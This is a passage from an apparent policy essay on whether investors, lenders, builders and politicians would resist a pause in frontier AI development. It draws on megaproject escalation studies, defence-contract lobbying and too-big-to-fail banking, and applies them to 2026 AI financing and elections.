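The weakest part of the study is its account of when the project reached the point of no return. Cantarelli and colleagues write that withdrawal was no longer an option after 1992, but also that the government could still have reconsidered until construction began. Both statements can be true only if the obstacle in 1992 was political. The researchers recommend interviewing the decision-makers, which they had not done.

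Compute commitments may work the same way. A developer that signs a multi-year compute contract has largely decided to keep training before it approves any particular run. A safety review just before each run would then come after the real decision, as the Dutch vote did. This would also fit the order of events at Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment shortly before it signed its largest contracts.

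### Expo 86 and the stages of escalation

Jerry Ross and Barry Staw, whose earlier experiment on personal responsibility used business students, wanted to see whether escalation also happened outside the laboratory. In *Expo 86* (1986) they studied British Columbia's decision to host a world's fair in Vancouver. A provincial minister proposed the fair in 1978, and the international body that licenses such events approved it in November 1980, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's entry *Expo 86*. In 1978 the province expected the fair to lose $6 million, and by 1985 it expected a loss of more than $300 million, but it still went ahead.

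Ross and Staw propose that different forces keep a project going at different times. At first the reasons lie in the project itself, such as its expected benefits and the cost of closing it down. When results disappoint, psychological forces add to these, as the people who launched the project justify themselves and interpret ambiguous news too favourably. Social pressure follows, because leaders who have made public promises lose face if they back down. Finally the project becomes part of the organisation, with its own staff, suppliers and political allies, and it can continue even after its original champions lose faith in it.

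This order matters for choosing a remedy. Replacing the executive who approved a project might work while the obstacles are psychological, but it would do little once other companies depend on the project. AI projects may have reached the organisational stage unusually early. SB Energy, for example, was substantially dependent on OpenAI before construction began at its Ohio site. However, Ross and Staw based their theory largely on one fair, which they chose because it was a clear example of escalation.

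The province may not have made a mistake. About 340,000 people came on the last day, and the governing party called an election on the strength of the fair's popularity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Expo '86*. The fair fell short of economic hopes, but the politicians who had refused to cancel it seem to have benefited. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, model escalation as a comparison between the expected costs and benefits of finishing a project and those of stopping it. In their model, managers can continue a poor project without being biased.

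### Objections to the research

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's work, arguing that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns. They said researchers should measure from the signing of the construction contract, when estimates are more accurate. They also objected that the original sample of 258 transport projects was not representative of transport projects in general.

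Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right starting point for measuring an overrun depends on the question. The contract price is fair for judging a builder, but judging whether decision-makers were well informed requires the figure they had when they decided. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had already said that their sample was unrepresentative. They think it makes projects look better than they are, because owners who keep good records and share them probably also manage well. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the dispute in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, arguing that the evidence for a psychological explanation of overruns rested on flawed methods.

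Flyvbjerg has the stronger argument for measuring cost overruns from approval, at least for the question of stopping projects, because that is when somebody could have said no. The causes of overruns are less settled. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui put more weight on changes in scope, and a project that grows after approval can go over budget without anyone having been optimistic or dishonest.

Another objection is that low estimates are useful. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that a "hiding hand" conceals a project's difficulties from its planners. He thought that planners who knew the difficulties would never start, but that once committed they find creative solutions, and the project often turns out well. If Hirschman was right, a rule that stopped projects at the first sign of trouble would end many good ones.

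Hirschman had studied 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested his idea on 2,062 and found that costs averaged 39% above the estimate and benefits 10% below it. Of the 327 projects for which they had both cost and benefit figures, only 22% fitted Hirschman's pattern. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had 90% more traffic. The test's main weakness is that it counts only the first year's use as a benefit. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein answer that projects that disappoint in their first year tend to keep disappointing. Some researchers still want benefits measured over a much longer period, according to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018). In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg accepts that Hirschman's pattern exists but not that it is typical.

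AI could be one of the exceptions and bring in far more revenue than its builders expected. That would not show whether a safety pause was justified, because these measures of cost and benefit leave out harm to people outside the project.

The most serious problem for the coalition argument is selection bias. Flyvbjerg and colleagues record a project's actual cost when it is complete, so cancelled projects are missing. A database of 11,011 finished projects therefore can't show how many others were abandoned. Cantarelli and colleagues chose their two railways partly because they were finished or nearly so. None of these studies gives a cancellation rate, and some large projects are abandoned at a late stage, including the Shoreham nuclear power station and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator.

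Flyvbjerg writes that lock-in typically makes it impossible to drop a failing megaproject altogether. He bases this on case studies, not on a count of how often such projects are dropped. The research is good evidence of how people justify continuing, but much weaker evidence that they seldom stop.

### Building in modules

Data centres also differ from railways in that companies can build them from repeated units. A campus consists of similar halls filled with identical racks of chips, and SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* counts more than 80 companies in the market for modular data centres. Flyvbjerg's *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) contrasts the Channel Tunnel, where demand has filled only a little over half of the fixed capacity, with wind farms and server farms, whose owners can add or remove units. A modular project can also be useful before it is finished, which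 a tunnel cannot. Tesla planned its Nevada battery factory as 21 blocks and had a first portion in production within about a year of starting construction, long before most of the blocks existed. If Tesla had stopped there, it would still have had a small working factory.

Modular projects also seem to keep to their budgets better. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average overrun of 12% for four modular types (solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines) and 54% for all other types. Nobody has a good way to measure how modular a project is, so they classified the types by judgement, and the four they picked are also the four with the lowest overruns. They counted pipelines, with a 14% overrun, as modular but not roads, with 15%. IT projects make up about half of the comparison group. Without them, its average overrun would be about 33%, which would narrow the gap but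 not close it.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues list data centres among the modular project types they would like to study, but have no data on them. The limited evidence available suggests that data centres overrun their budgets more than solar projects do. Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz that the price of a Michigan campus Related Digital is building for Oracle rose from $7 billion to $16 billion in about a year. Related Digital did not explain the difference, so the two figures may cover different things. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* estimates that a facility budgeted at $1 billion usually costs $1.3 billion, but nPlan sells forecasts to builders and benefits when they worry about overruns.

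Power supply is one reason a campus may be less modular than its buildings. According to Duke Deep Tech, Hunt Ryan, an executive at the construction company Bechtel, argues that at the largest scale the power plant and the computing are a single asset. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a power plant for ten halls that cost $1 billion each, then stops after four. The four halls work, but 60% of the plant, worth $1.8 billion, has nothing to supply unless the owner can sell the electricity elsewhere. That loss is still much smaller than the loss from abandoning a tunnel.

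Companies do stop between units of a project. The Stargate partners halted planned sites in Britain and Norway and decided not to expand their main site in Texas, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. Contracts may be harder to scale back than buildings. A company that builds four data halls and cancels the fifth still owes the same minimum payments under a 20-year take-or-pay contract for power to all five.

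Modular construction also makes some kinds of pause harder. It is fast, which leaves less time to object between approval and operation. And a project that keeps to its budget has fewer crises that might make its owners reconsider.

### Companies instead of ministries

Flyvbjerg's best-known early findings are about public transport projects, and the 2002 study had too little data to compare public and private projects. The larger database allows that comparison. Businesses are just as likely as government agencies to misjudge the costs and risks of big investments, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023).

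A bankruptcy can change who owns a project without stopping it, as happened with the Channel Tunnel. Its private owner, Eurotunnel, told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget. Revenue was half the forecast. Eurotunnel became insolvent and many of its investors lost their money, but the trains still run.

Private owners who misjudge a project's costs may still be better than governments at stopping it. A minister who cancels a railway has to admit a failure in public and gets little in return, whereas a company's shareholders may approve of a cancellation, as the rise in Alphabet's and Microsoft's shares in September 2026 suggests. Private lenders also put their own money at risk, and Flyvbjerg notes that banks usually commission their own forecasts instead of trusting the promoter's. In Ohio, though, lenders'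 doubts about relying on OpenAI led to a guarantee from Nvidia rather than a cancellation. Lenders' caution won't stop a project if another member of the coalition is willing to take on the risk.

The theory of low estimates also needs adjusting for AI. AI companies have little reason to understate their spending, since a large figure, such as Stargate's $500 billion, impresses investors and governments. They may instead have underestimated the cost of safety. Anthropic made its 2023 pause commitment before it knew what the strictest safeguards would involve, and dropped the commitment partly because one company might be unable to build them alone. This resembles a project that wins approval on a low estimate.

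Most of this research concerns whether owners abandon a project, and pausing one is a much smaller step. Flyvbjerg writes that people often pause troubled megaprojects, reorganise them, and then carry on. Delay costs money, but not a ruinous amount. In a large set of construction projects, each extra year was associated with a cost overrun 4.64 percentage points higher, or about $1.2 billion for a project the size of London's $26 billion Crossrail line. Those projects all had a completion date to return to. A six-week delay in training is similar, because suppliers can plan around it. A pause that lasts until researchers solve an open problem in AI safety has no such date, and it would look much more like a cancellation to a lender or a builder.

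## How spreading a project widely protects it politically

A lender or builder who fears that a pause will become a cancellation can ask politicians for help. The third premise of the coalition argument, that those who would bear the cost of a pause can influence the decision, depends partly on whether politicians respond. American defence contractors have decades of practice at getting a response, mainly by giving as many politicians as possible a local reason to care. AI companies have a much shorter record, which now includes the November 2026 elections.

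### Why breadth should help

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake. In 2009, for example, the US Senate had to decide whether to spend another $1.75 billion on the F-22 fighter, less than $6 for each American. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and its partners said the plane supported 95,000 jobs, so the same money came to about $18,000 per job. A machinist working on the plane therefore had far more reason to write to a senator than most taxpayers did.

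The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) why such groups often need to persuade only a few people. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A new American law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so a project's supporters can defeat a hostile law by winning over any one of them.

Defense contractors can also win political support by choosing where to put the work. The journalist James Fallows, quoted in *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States*, reckoned that two $5 million contracts in different congressional districts are twice as good as one $10 million contract. The military reformer Chuck Spinney called spreading work this way "business as usual", according to the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Other industries may do something similar.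 De Figueiredo and Raiha argue in *Economic Influence Activities and the Strategic Location of Investment* that firms put more jobs in the districts of members of Congress whose committees oversee those firms.

### The B-1 bomber

The B-1 bomber is the standard example of a weapon that survived because of its contracts. *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary*, by the journalist Nick Kotz, describes how the Air Force and the manufacturer, Rockwell International, lobbied for it from an office in the Pentagon. Congress had curbed the power of the committee chairmen who used to push weapons through in the early 1970s, so the plane's supporters needed many more votes. They matched each member of Congress with the person most likely to persuade them. For Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, they chose a lobbyist for Avco, which had a subcontract potentially worth $1 billion to build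 the wings in Nashville.

President Carter cancelled production anyway on 30 June 1977, saying that the plane was very expensive and that better cruise missiles had made it unnecessary. Nineteen days later the Senate voted 71 to 27 against cutting $200 million from research on the plane, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 306*. But senators also voted 58 to 37 to take back $462 million meant for building more of the planes (Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 662*). Together these votes turned the cancellation into something closer to a pause. Four prototypes kept flying because Congress insisted on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Send-Off for Last B-1 Bomber*.

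President Reagan restarted production of the B-1 bomber in October 1981, and the Air Force eventually received 100 planes. By then the $28 billion project had given contracts to 5,200 companies in 48 states. That count includes the production Reagan ordered, so fewer companies probably had a stake when President Carter canceled the bomber in 1977.

Kotz mainly credits lobbying and contracts. *A Tale of Two Bombers* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) instead attributes the plane's return to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, a failed hostage rescue in Iran and a campaign promise by Reagan. It also describes the test flights as the Pentagon's own insurance. The contracts already existed in 1977 and did not prevent the cancellation, so they can't fully explain the revival. They probably helped keep the prototypes flying, which left Reagan something to revive.

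### Do local jobs change votes?

The F-35 fighter has an even wider network. Lockheed Martin claimed that the program would sustain 125,000 jobs in 46 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says* (2014). In 2011 it counted more than 1,000 suppliers, according to the Project on Government Oversight's *Buying the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Caucus* (2011). Kapstein argues in *Capturing Fortress Europe* that the promise of jobs and technology also won over politicians in partner countries.

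William Hartung (2014), in *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn't Working Anymore*, estimated that the project supported about half as many jobs as Lockheed claimed, and that more than half of those were in Texas and California. The summary of his full report, reprinted in *@LockheedMartin Report* (2014), found that eleven of the 46 states had fewer than a dozen jobs each, which is unlikely to be enough for a senator to fight for the project.

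Spreading the work widely did not save the F-22 either. More than 200 members of the House, 44 senators and 12 governors signed letters in its favour. But the defence secretary, Robert Gates, wanted to end production, and President Obama had threatened a veto (Baker, 2009, *Obama praises Senate vote on F-22 funding*). The Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the plane's funding. Local jobs did influence some of the 40 senators who voted to keep it. HuffPost's *Senate Beats Back Military-Industrial Complex In Historic Vote* analysed the roll call and concluded that regional interests mattered more than ideology, since 14 Democrats broke with their president. In 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to end a second engine for the F-35, although General Electric would have built it near the Speaker's own district in Ohio (KUNC, 2011, *Whether GOP Or Democrats, Lawmakers Find Home Turf Cuts Tough*).

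The table shows how widely work on four aircraft was claimed to be spread and what happened to each one. The B-2 figures for states and districts come from a forum post, *Political Engineering*, and are the least reliable.

| Aircraft | Claimed spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 | 5,200 companies in 48 states | Carter cancelled it and Reagan revived it |
| B-2 | 46 states and 383 of 435 House districts | The Air Force got 21 of a planned 132 |
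| F-22 | 95,000 jobs in 44 states | The Pentagon stopped at 187 |
| F-35 | 125,000 jobs in 46 states | Production continues |

All four projects spread work across almost every state, but their outcomes differed widely. The end of the Cold War led to cuts to the B-2 that its contracts could not prevent. Spreading the work may still have delayed the cuts or made them smaller, but we can't tell from the outcomes alone.

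Studies of votes in Congress show a similar pattern. Thorpe writes in *The American Warfare State* that most quantitative research finds no systematic effect of local defence benefits on members' support for military spending. But when she accounts for how heavily a local economy relies on the military industry, she finds a strong interest in continued spending among a critical subset of members. This fits the F-22 vote but counts against Fallows' arithmetic, since a $3 million contract hardly matters to a district with a large and varied economy. A few districts that depend heavily on a project may protect it better than many that depend on it only slightly.

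Some of the evidence for a larger effect is hard to interpret. Employees of the F-35's four top contractors gave almost twice as much to members of a congressional caucus supporting the plane as to other members, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers who back Joint Strike Fighter get more cash from contractors* (2011). The employees may have been rewarding members who already agreed with them. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, argues from case studies that Congress alters defence programmes mostly to protect local jobs. He picked cases in which Congress had made changes, so they cannot show how often local jobs failed to save a programme.

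### Who gains from AI projects

A data centre brings a town construction work, new infrastructure and property tax, and gives the local utility a very large customer. But a campus that needs thousands of builders for a few years needs only a small permanent staff afterwards, whereas a weapons factory employs people for as long as production lasts. Much of the money also goes on chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan. Few places therefore come to rely, in Thorpe's terms, on a finished data centre.

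The harms of data centres are also local, and residents worry about water, electricity demand, noise and land (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A factory that makes bomber wings has few neighbours who want it closed, and taxpayers everywhere share its cost. Olson's logic is partly reversed for data centres, because the people living nearby bear concentrated losses and have good reason to organise.

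State subsidies have created more critics. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection by the group Good Jobs First that the cost is approaching $3.3 billion. That is roughly $100 for each Texan, enough to become a campaign issue. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there in November, wants to end the exemption. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions.

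Shareholders form a much larger group with something to lose. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI and that a record third of US wealth is in those same shares. These figures are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the whole stock market makes up about 83% of US wealth, leaving little room for homes and private businesses. The third probably refers to all shares, in which case AI-linked shares would make up about 13% of US wealth.

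That is still a lot of money, but most of its owners are like Olson's taxpayer. Someone with a pension fund may lose money if AI shares fall but is unlikely to lobby about it. The exposure probably matters more because politicians fear a crash, and that fear could also affect whether a government would rescue a failing developer. But this fear has limits. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell after the midterms because investors expected the Democrats' victory to slow data centre construction. Those investors evidently didn't expect the damage to their portfolios to deter the Democrats.

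### What campaign money bought in 2026

AI companies and their investors also tried to win political support directly, mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

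Some of the money spent against the industry's side came from inside the industry. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, of which the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups favouring stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Anthropic, a coalition member with $900.9 billion of compute commitments, gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, the main network on the safety side. Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

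The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. If the aim was to deter other politicians from supporting regulation, the result was ambiguous at best.

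Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending in the general election had gone to close races. The largest sum was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, and Gage counts two other losses and no wins for the network in competitive races. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

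Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less, and expects a law early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. This kind of spending is supposed to work through fear. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied, built a reputation for winning by backing safe candidates. Its main network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

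These defeats are weaker evidence than they look, because Democrats won heavily almost everywhere. Most of the Republicans whom the safety network supported also lost. All 11 industry-friendly candidates targeted for defeat lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The results show that the industry's money could not overcome a national swing, but they are little guide to its effect in an ordinary year. Any new law would also need President Trump's signature.

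### Votes against data centres

The local ballot results are harder to attribute to a partisan swing. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several towns there banned all data centres or those using more than 25 megawatts.

Measures reach a ballot mostly where people already object, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition in the average town. A Bowling Green State University poll, which is less open to that problem, found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio already has more than 200 of them, and SB Energy plans to build there for OpenAI, so if hosting the industry created loyal defenders, they should be visible there by now.

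Local objections have become a wider political force. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia by linking high electricity bills to data centres, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. After the 2026 results, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US data centre capacity, Hashim reported.

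It is less certain how many votes for Congress AI decided. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Both could be true if many of those voters would have chosen the same party anyway.

On this evidence, each new data centre adds opponents faster than defenders, at least once people know what it will look like next door. Weapons programmes usually follow the opposite pattern, with each new subcontractor adding a few defenders and almost no local opponents. Suppliers and shareholders remain a broad constituency for the AI industry in Washington, but they have not yet shown that they can turn their support into votes.

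### Building sites and training runs

A data centre needs land, power, water and permits, and its opponents can often stop it by persuading just one of the bodies that grant them. In New Mexico, for example, the state land office repeatedly refused a route for the gas pipeline meant to supply a site for OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *美国“反抗浪潮”愈演愈烈，甲骨文巨型数据中心遭遇“不可抗力”* (2026). A company that spreads its sites over more places has to satisfy more of these bodies.

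A training run in a finished data centre needs no local permit. Stopping one through Congress requires the support of the House, the Senate and the president, so the developer can block the attempt by keeping any one of them on its side. This requirement is the best political protection a training run has, and it would exist even if the investor coalition were small. A national rulebook that overrode state law would strengthen the protection by preventing 50 state legislatures from acting on their own. State politicians introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework that focused on pre-empting such laws.

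The executive branch can act without a new law, and the breadth of the coalition did not stop it from doing so in 2026. Besides the June order on Anthropic's models, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, publicly objected, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes a pro-AI movement split over whether security concerns outweighed the race with China. Delaying a model did not take a factory away from any town, so local politicians who might have defended a building site had no reason to object.

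Developers also have few districts of their own to rely on. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, perhaps has the most jobs at stake in frontier AI development. In November, with the safety network's support, the city's seat in Congress went to Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and is one of the best-known AI regulators.

Protecting a building site therefore does little to protect a training run, at least in the short term. Builders and landlords get their money whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, so a training pause of a few weeks gives them no reason to object. Opposition to new sites could even make such a pause cheaper by keeping computing scarce. In a pause of a year or more, developers would start to cancel future sites, which would give construction unions, utilities and chip suppliers a reason to ask their representatives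 for help, but in states where many voters had just asked for fewer data centres.

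## Too big to fail, and what a rescue would keep running

Governments sometimes rescue companies despite public opposition. American voters disliked the bank bailouts of 2008, but Congress funded them because it feared what a collapse would do to everyone else. If lenders to AI projects expect a similar rescue, they have less reason to worry about whether a developer can repay its debts. The government would also have a financial reason to oppose any pause that might bankrupt the developer.

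A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect a government to rescue it. Size alone is not enough. In 2002 WorldCom, an American telephone and internet company, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history, listing $107 billion of assets. Nobody rescued it, and its investors took the losses. Its network kept carrying calls and data, and it left bankruptcy two years later with most of its debt gone.

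Governments also support companies for strategic reasons. The Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 because it wanted advanced chip production in America. A government can also do a favour for a company whose owners it likes. The motive matters a lot for a pause, because officials who fear a financial crisis will want lenders to get their money, which requires no new models, while officials who want to stay ahead of China would probably pay for the next training run.

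### How the expectation of a rescue encourages risk

The phrase "too big to fail" caught on after the rescue of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, in May 1984. Continental had grown quickly by lending to oil and gas companies and had bought about $1 billion of loans from a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. When rumours spread that Continental would fail too, foreign lenders withdrew their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured only $100,000 per depositor, but it promised to protect every depositor and general creditor in full. It later took 80% of the bank and replaced its top managers, and the old shareholders lost almost everything.

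The authorities acted because about 2,300 smaller banks had money in Continental and might have failed with it. They may have overestimated the danger. Congressional staff later calculated that even if creditors had lost 60% of their money, only 27 of those banks would have become insolvent. But the officials had days to decide, and underestimating the danger could have started a panic.

That September, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told Congress that regulators would not let the 11 largest banks fail. In *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw (1990) found that these banks' shares rose by about 1.3% on average, while the shares of banks left off the list fell. Lenders who expect a rescue charge less and ask fewer questions, so the bank can borrow more and take larger risks. Its shareholders keep the profit if the risks pay off,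 and the public covers part of the loss if they don't, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The 2008 crisis showed how much damage can follow when investors wrongly expect a rescue. The Federal Reserve helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, so many investors expected help for Lehman Brothers, which was larger. Lehman got none and filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay investors in full, and customers rushed to withdraw from similar funds. Also on 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks around the world protection against losses on mortgages. AIG's failure would have caused losses at many of those banks at the same time.

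The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in its April 2014 *Global Financial Stability Report* that expected government support still let the largest American banks borrow for about 0.15 percentage points less in 2013. In the euro area, the advantage was 0.6 to 0.9 points. The US Government Accountability Office found the same year that the American advantage had been clear during the crisis but had since shrunk or even reversed. The IMF has counted $650 billion of debt in circular AI deals. An advantage of 0.15 to 0.9 points on that amount would save borrowers about $1 billion to $6 billion a year, far less than the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes for its next year of computing. The expectation of a rescue would matter more if it persuaded lenders to finance projects they would otherwise refuse.

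### How far a developer's losses would spread

Much of the debt behind OpenAI belongs to its partners. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) breaks down the total that the Financial Times counted in November 2025. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had borrowed $30 billion. Blue Owl and the data centre builder Crusoe had borrowed $28 billion, and banks were discussing another $38 billion in loans with Oracle and the builder Vantage. If OpenAI stopped paying, these companies would take the first losses, followed by their lenders.

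The largest technology companies have also begun to borrow much more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud businesses, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings. The hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

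The size of a debt is a poor guide to how far losses on it would spread. The roughly $1.3 trillion of American subprime mortgages in 2007 did so much damage because banks and funds had financed them with short-term loans that lenders could withdraw at once. AI companies rely more on bonds and leases that last for years. A lender can refuse to finance the next data centre, but it usually can't demand early repayment of existing loans unless the borrower breaks the terms. Trouble at an AI developer would therefore probably unfold over months, giving the authorities more time than they had with Continental or Lehman.

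The connections between the companies are more worrying. Writing for the IMF in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report that 14 circular deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. That is about $2.15 of promised revenue for each dollar of debt, but the revenue must also pay for power, staff and replacement chips. If a key company ran into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, their shares would fall, and their debt would become riskier.

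Vamvakidis and Wu also report that in the IMF's latest stress test, a severe downturn would push banks with 22% of global banking assets below their minimum capital, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers a general downturn, so it doesn't measure how much of the banks' lending depends on AI. Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, could also pass on losses, as could pension funds and insurers. Vamvakidis and Wu want limits on banks' exposure to AI and private credit.

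Central bankers have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and that December it warned that deeper links between AI firms and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others.

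So far it has not spread much. According to Morningstar, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. That is reassuring about a fall in share prices, which makes shareholders poorer, but a default would hit lenders, some of whom have their own debts to pay.

The cost of insuring a company's debt is another clue, because it should be low if investors expect a rescue. Edwards reported that in November 2025, five-year credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a company failing to repay, cost about 6.4% a year for CoreWeave and about 1% for Oracle. On the usual assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, CoreWeave's price implied roughly an 11% chance of default each year. Few investors would pay that much if they expected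 the government to cover CoreWeave's debts. Lenders also would not have wanted Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site in 2026 if they had counted on a federal one.

On this evidence, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is too big to fail on its own. Other developers sell similar services, and markets do not seem to expect a rescue. The failure of several large borrowers at once would be more dangerous. Because of the opacity the Bank describes, officials who cannot see who owes what to whom may rescue a firm as a precaution, as they may have done with Continental.

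A long pause by every developer could look much like the crisis that financial authorities fear. Vamvakidis and Wu's risk scenario begins with faltering AI investment and profits. A joint pause of a year or more would probably cause both, so finance ministries might oppose it even if no developer had defaulted. They would have less reason to oppose a short pause, or one that let developers keep selling existing models.

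### The dispute over a federal backstop

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the clearest public suggestion that the government should share these risks. In an interview on 5 November 2025, she said the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips. She added that a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let companies borrow more against the same equipment. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". She soon retracted the word "backstop", writing that OpenAI was not seeking one for its commitments.

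Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that lose in the market. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout of AI. He argued that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would take the place of one that failed. That is a good argument against rescuing a single developer, but it is much weaker if they all get into trouble for the same reason.

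Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, was not satisfied, and pointed out in a letter to Altman on 28 January that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the industry as a whole. Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It had also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electricity grid equipment.

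Warren treated these requests as groundwork for a bailout, but they would affect a pause in different ways. A tax credit makes a data centre cheaper to build and has served its purpose once the centre exists. A loan guarantee repays the lender if the borrower defaults, so the lender has much less reason to ask what a pause would do to the borrower's income.

The letter's figures are also rough. Warren estimated a gap of up to $300 billion between OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments and its projected sales from 2028 to 2033. The estimate omits about $110 billion of sales that her own figures imply for 2025 to 2027, which makes the gap look larger, but it also omits every cost besides the commitments, which makes it look smaller. She asked what OpenAI would do if its models stopped improving and demand failed to appear. None of her questions mentioned a safety pause, although a long one could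 cause the same revenue shortfall.

Senator Warren asked for answers by 13 February. The White House had never answered her November letter about the same issue, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

By the summer OpenAI had gone from asking the government for help to offering it a stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that talks were at an early stage and came as political pressure on the company rose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a public wealth fund, which would share the returns from AI with citizens at no cost to taxpayers.

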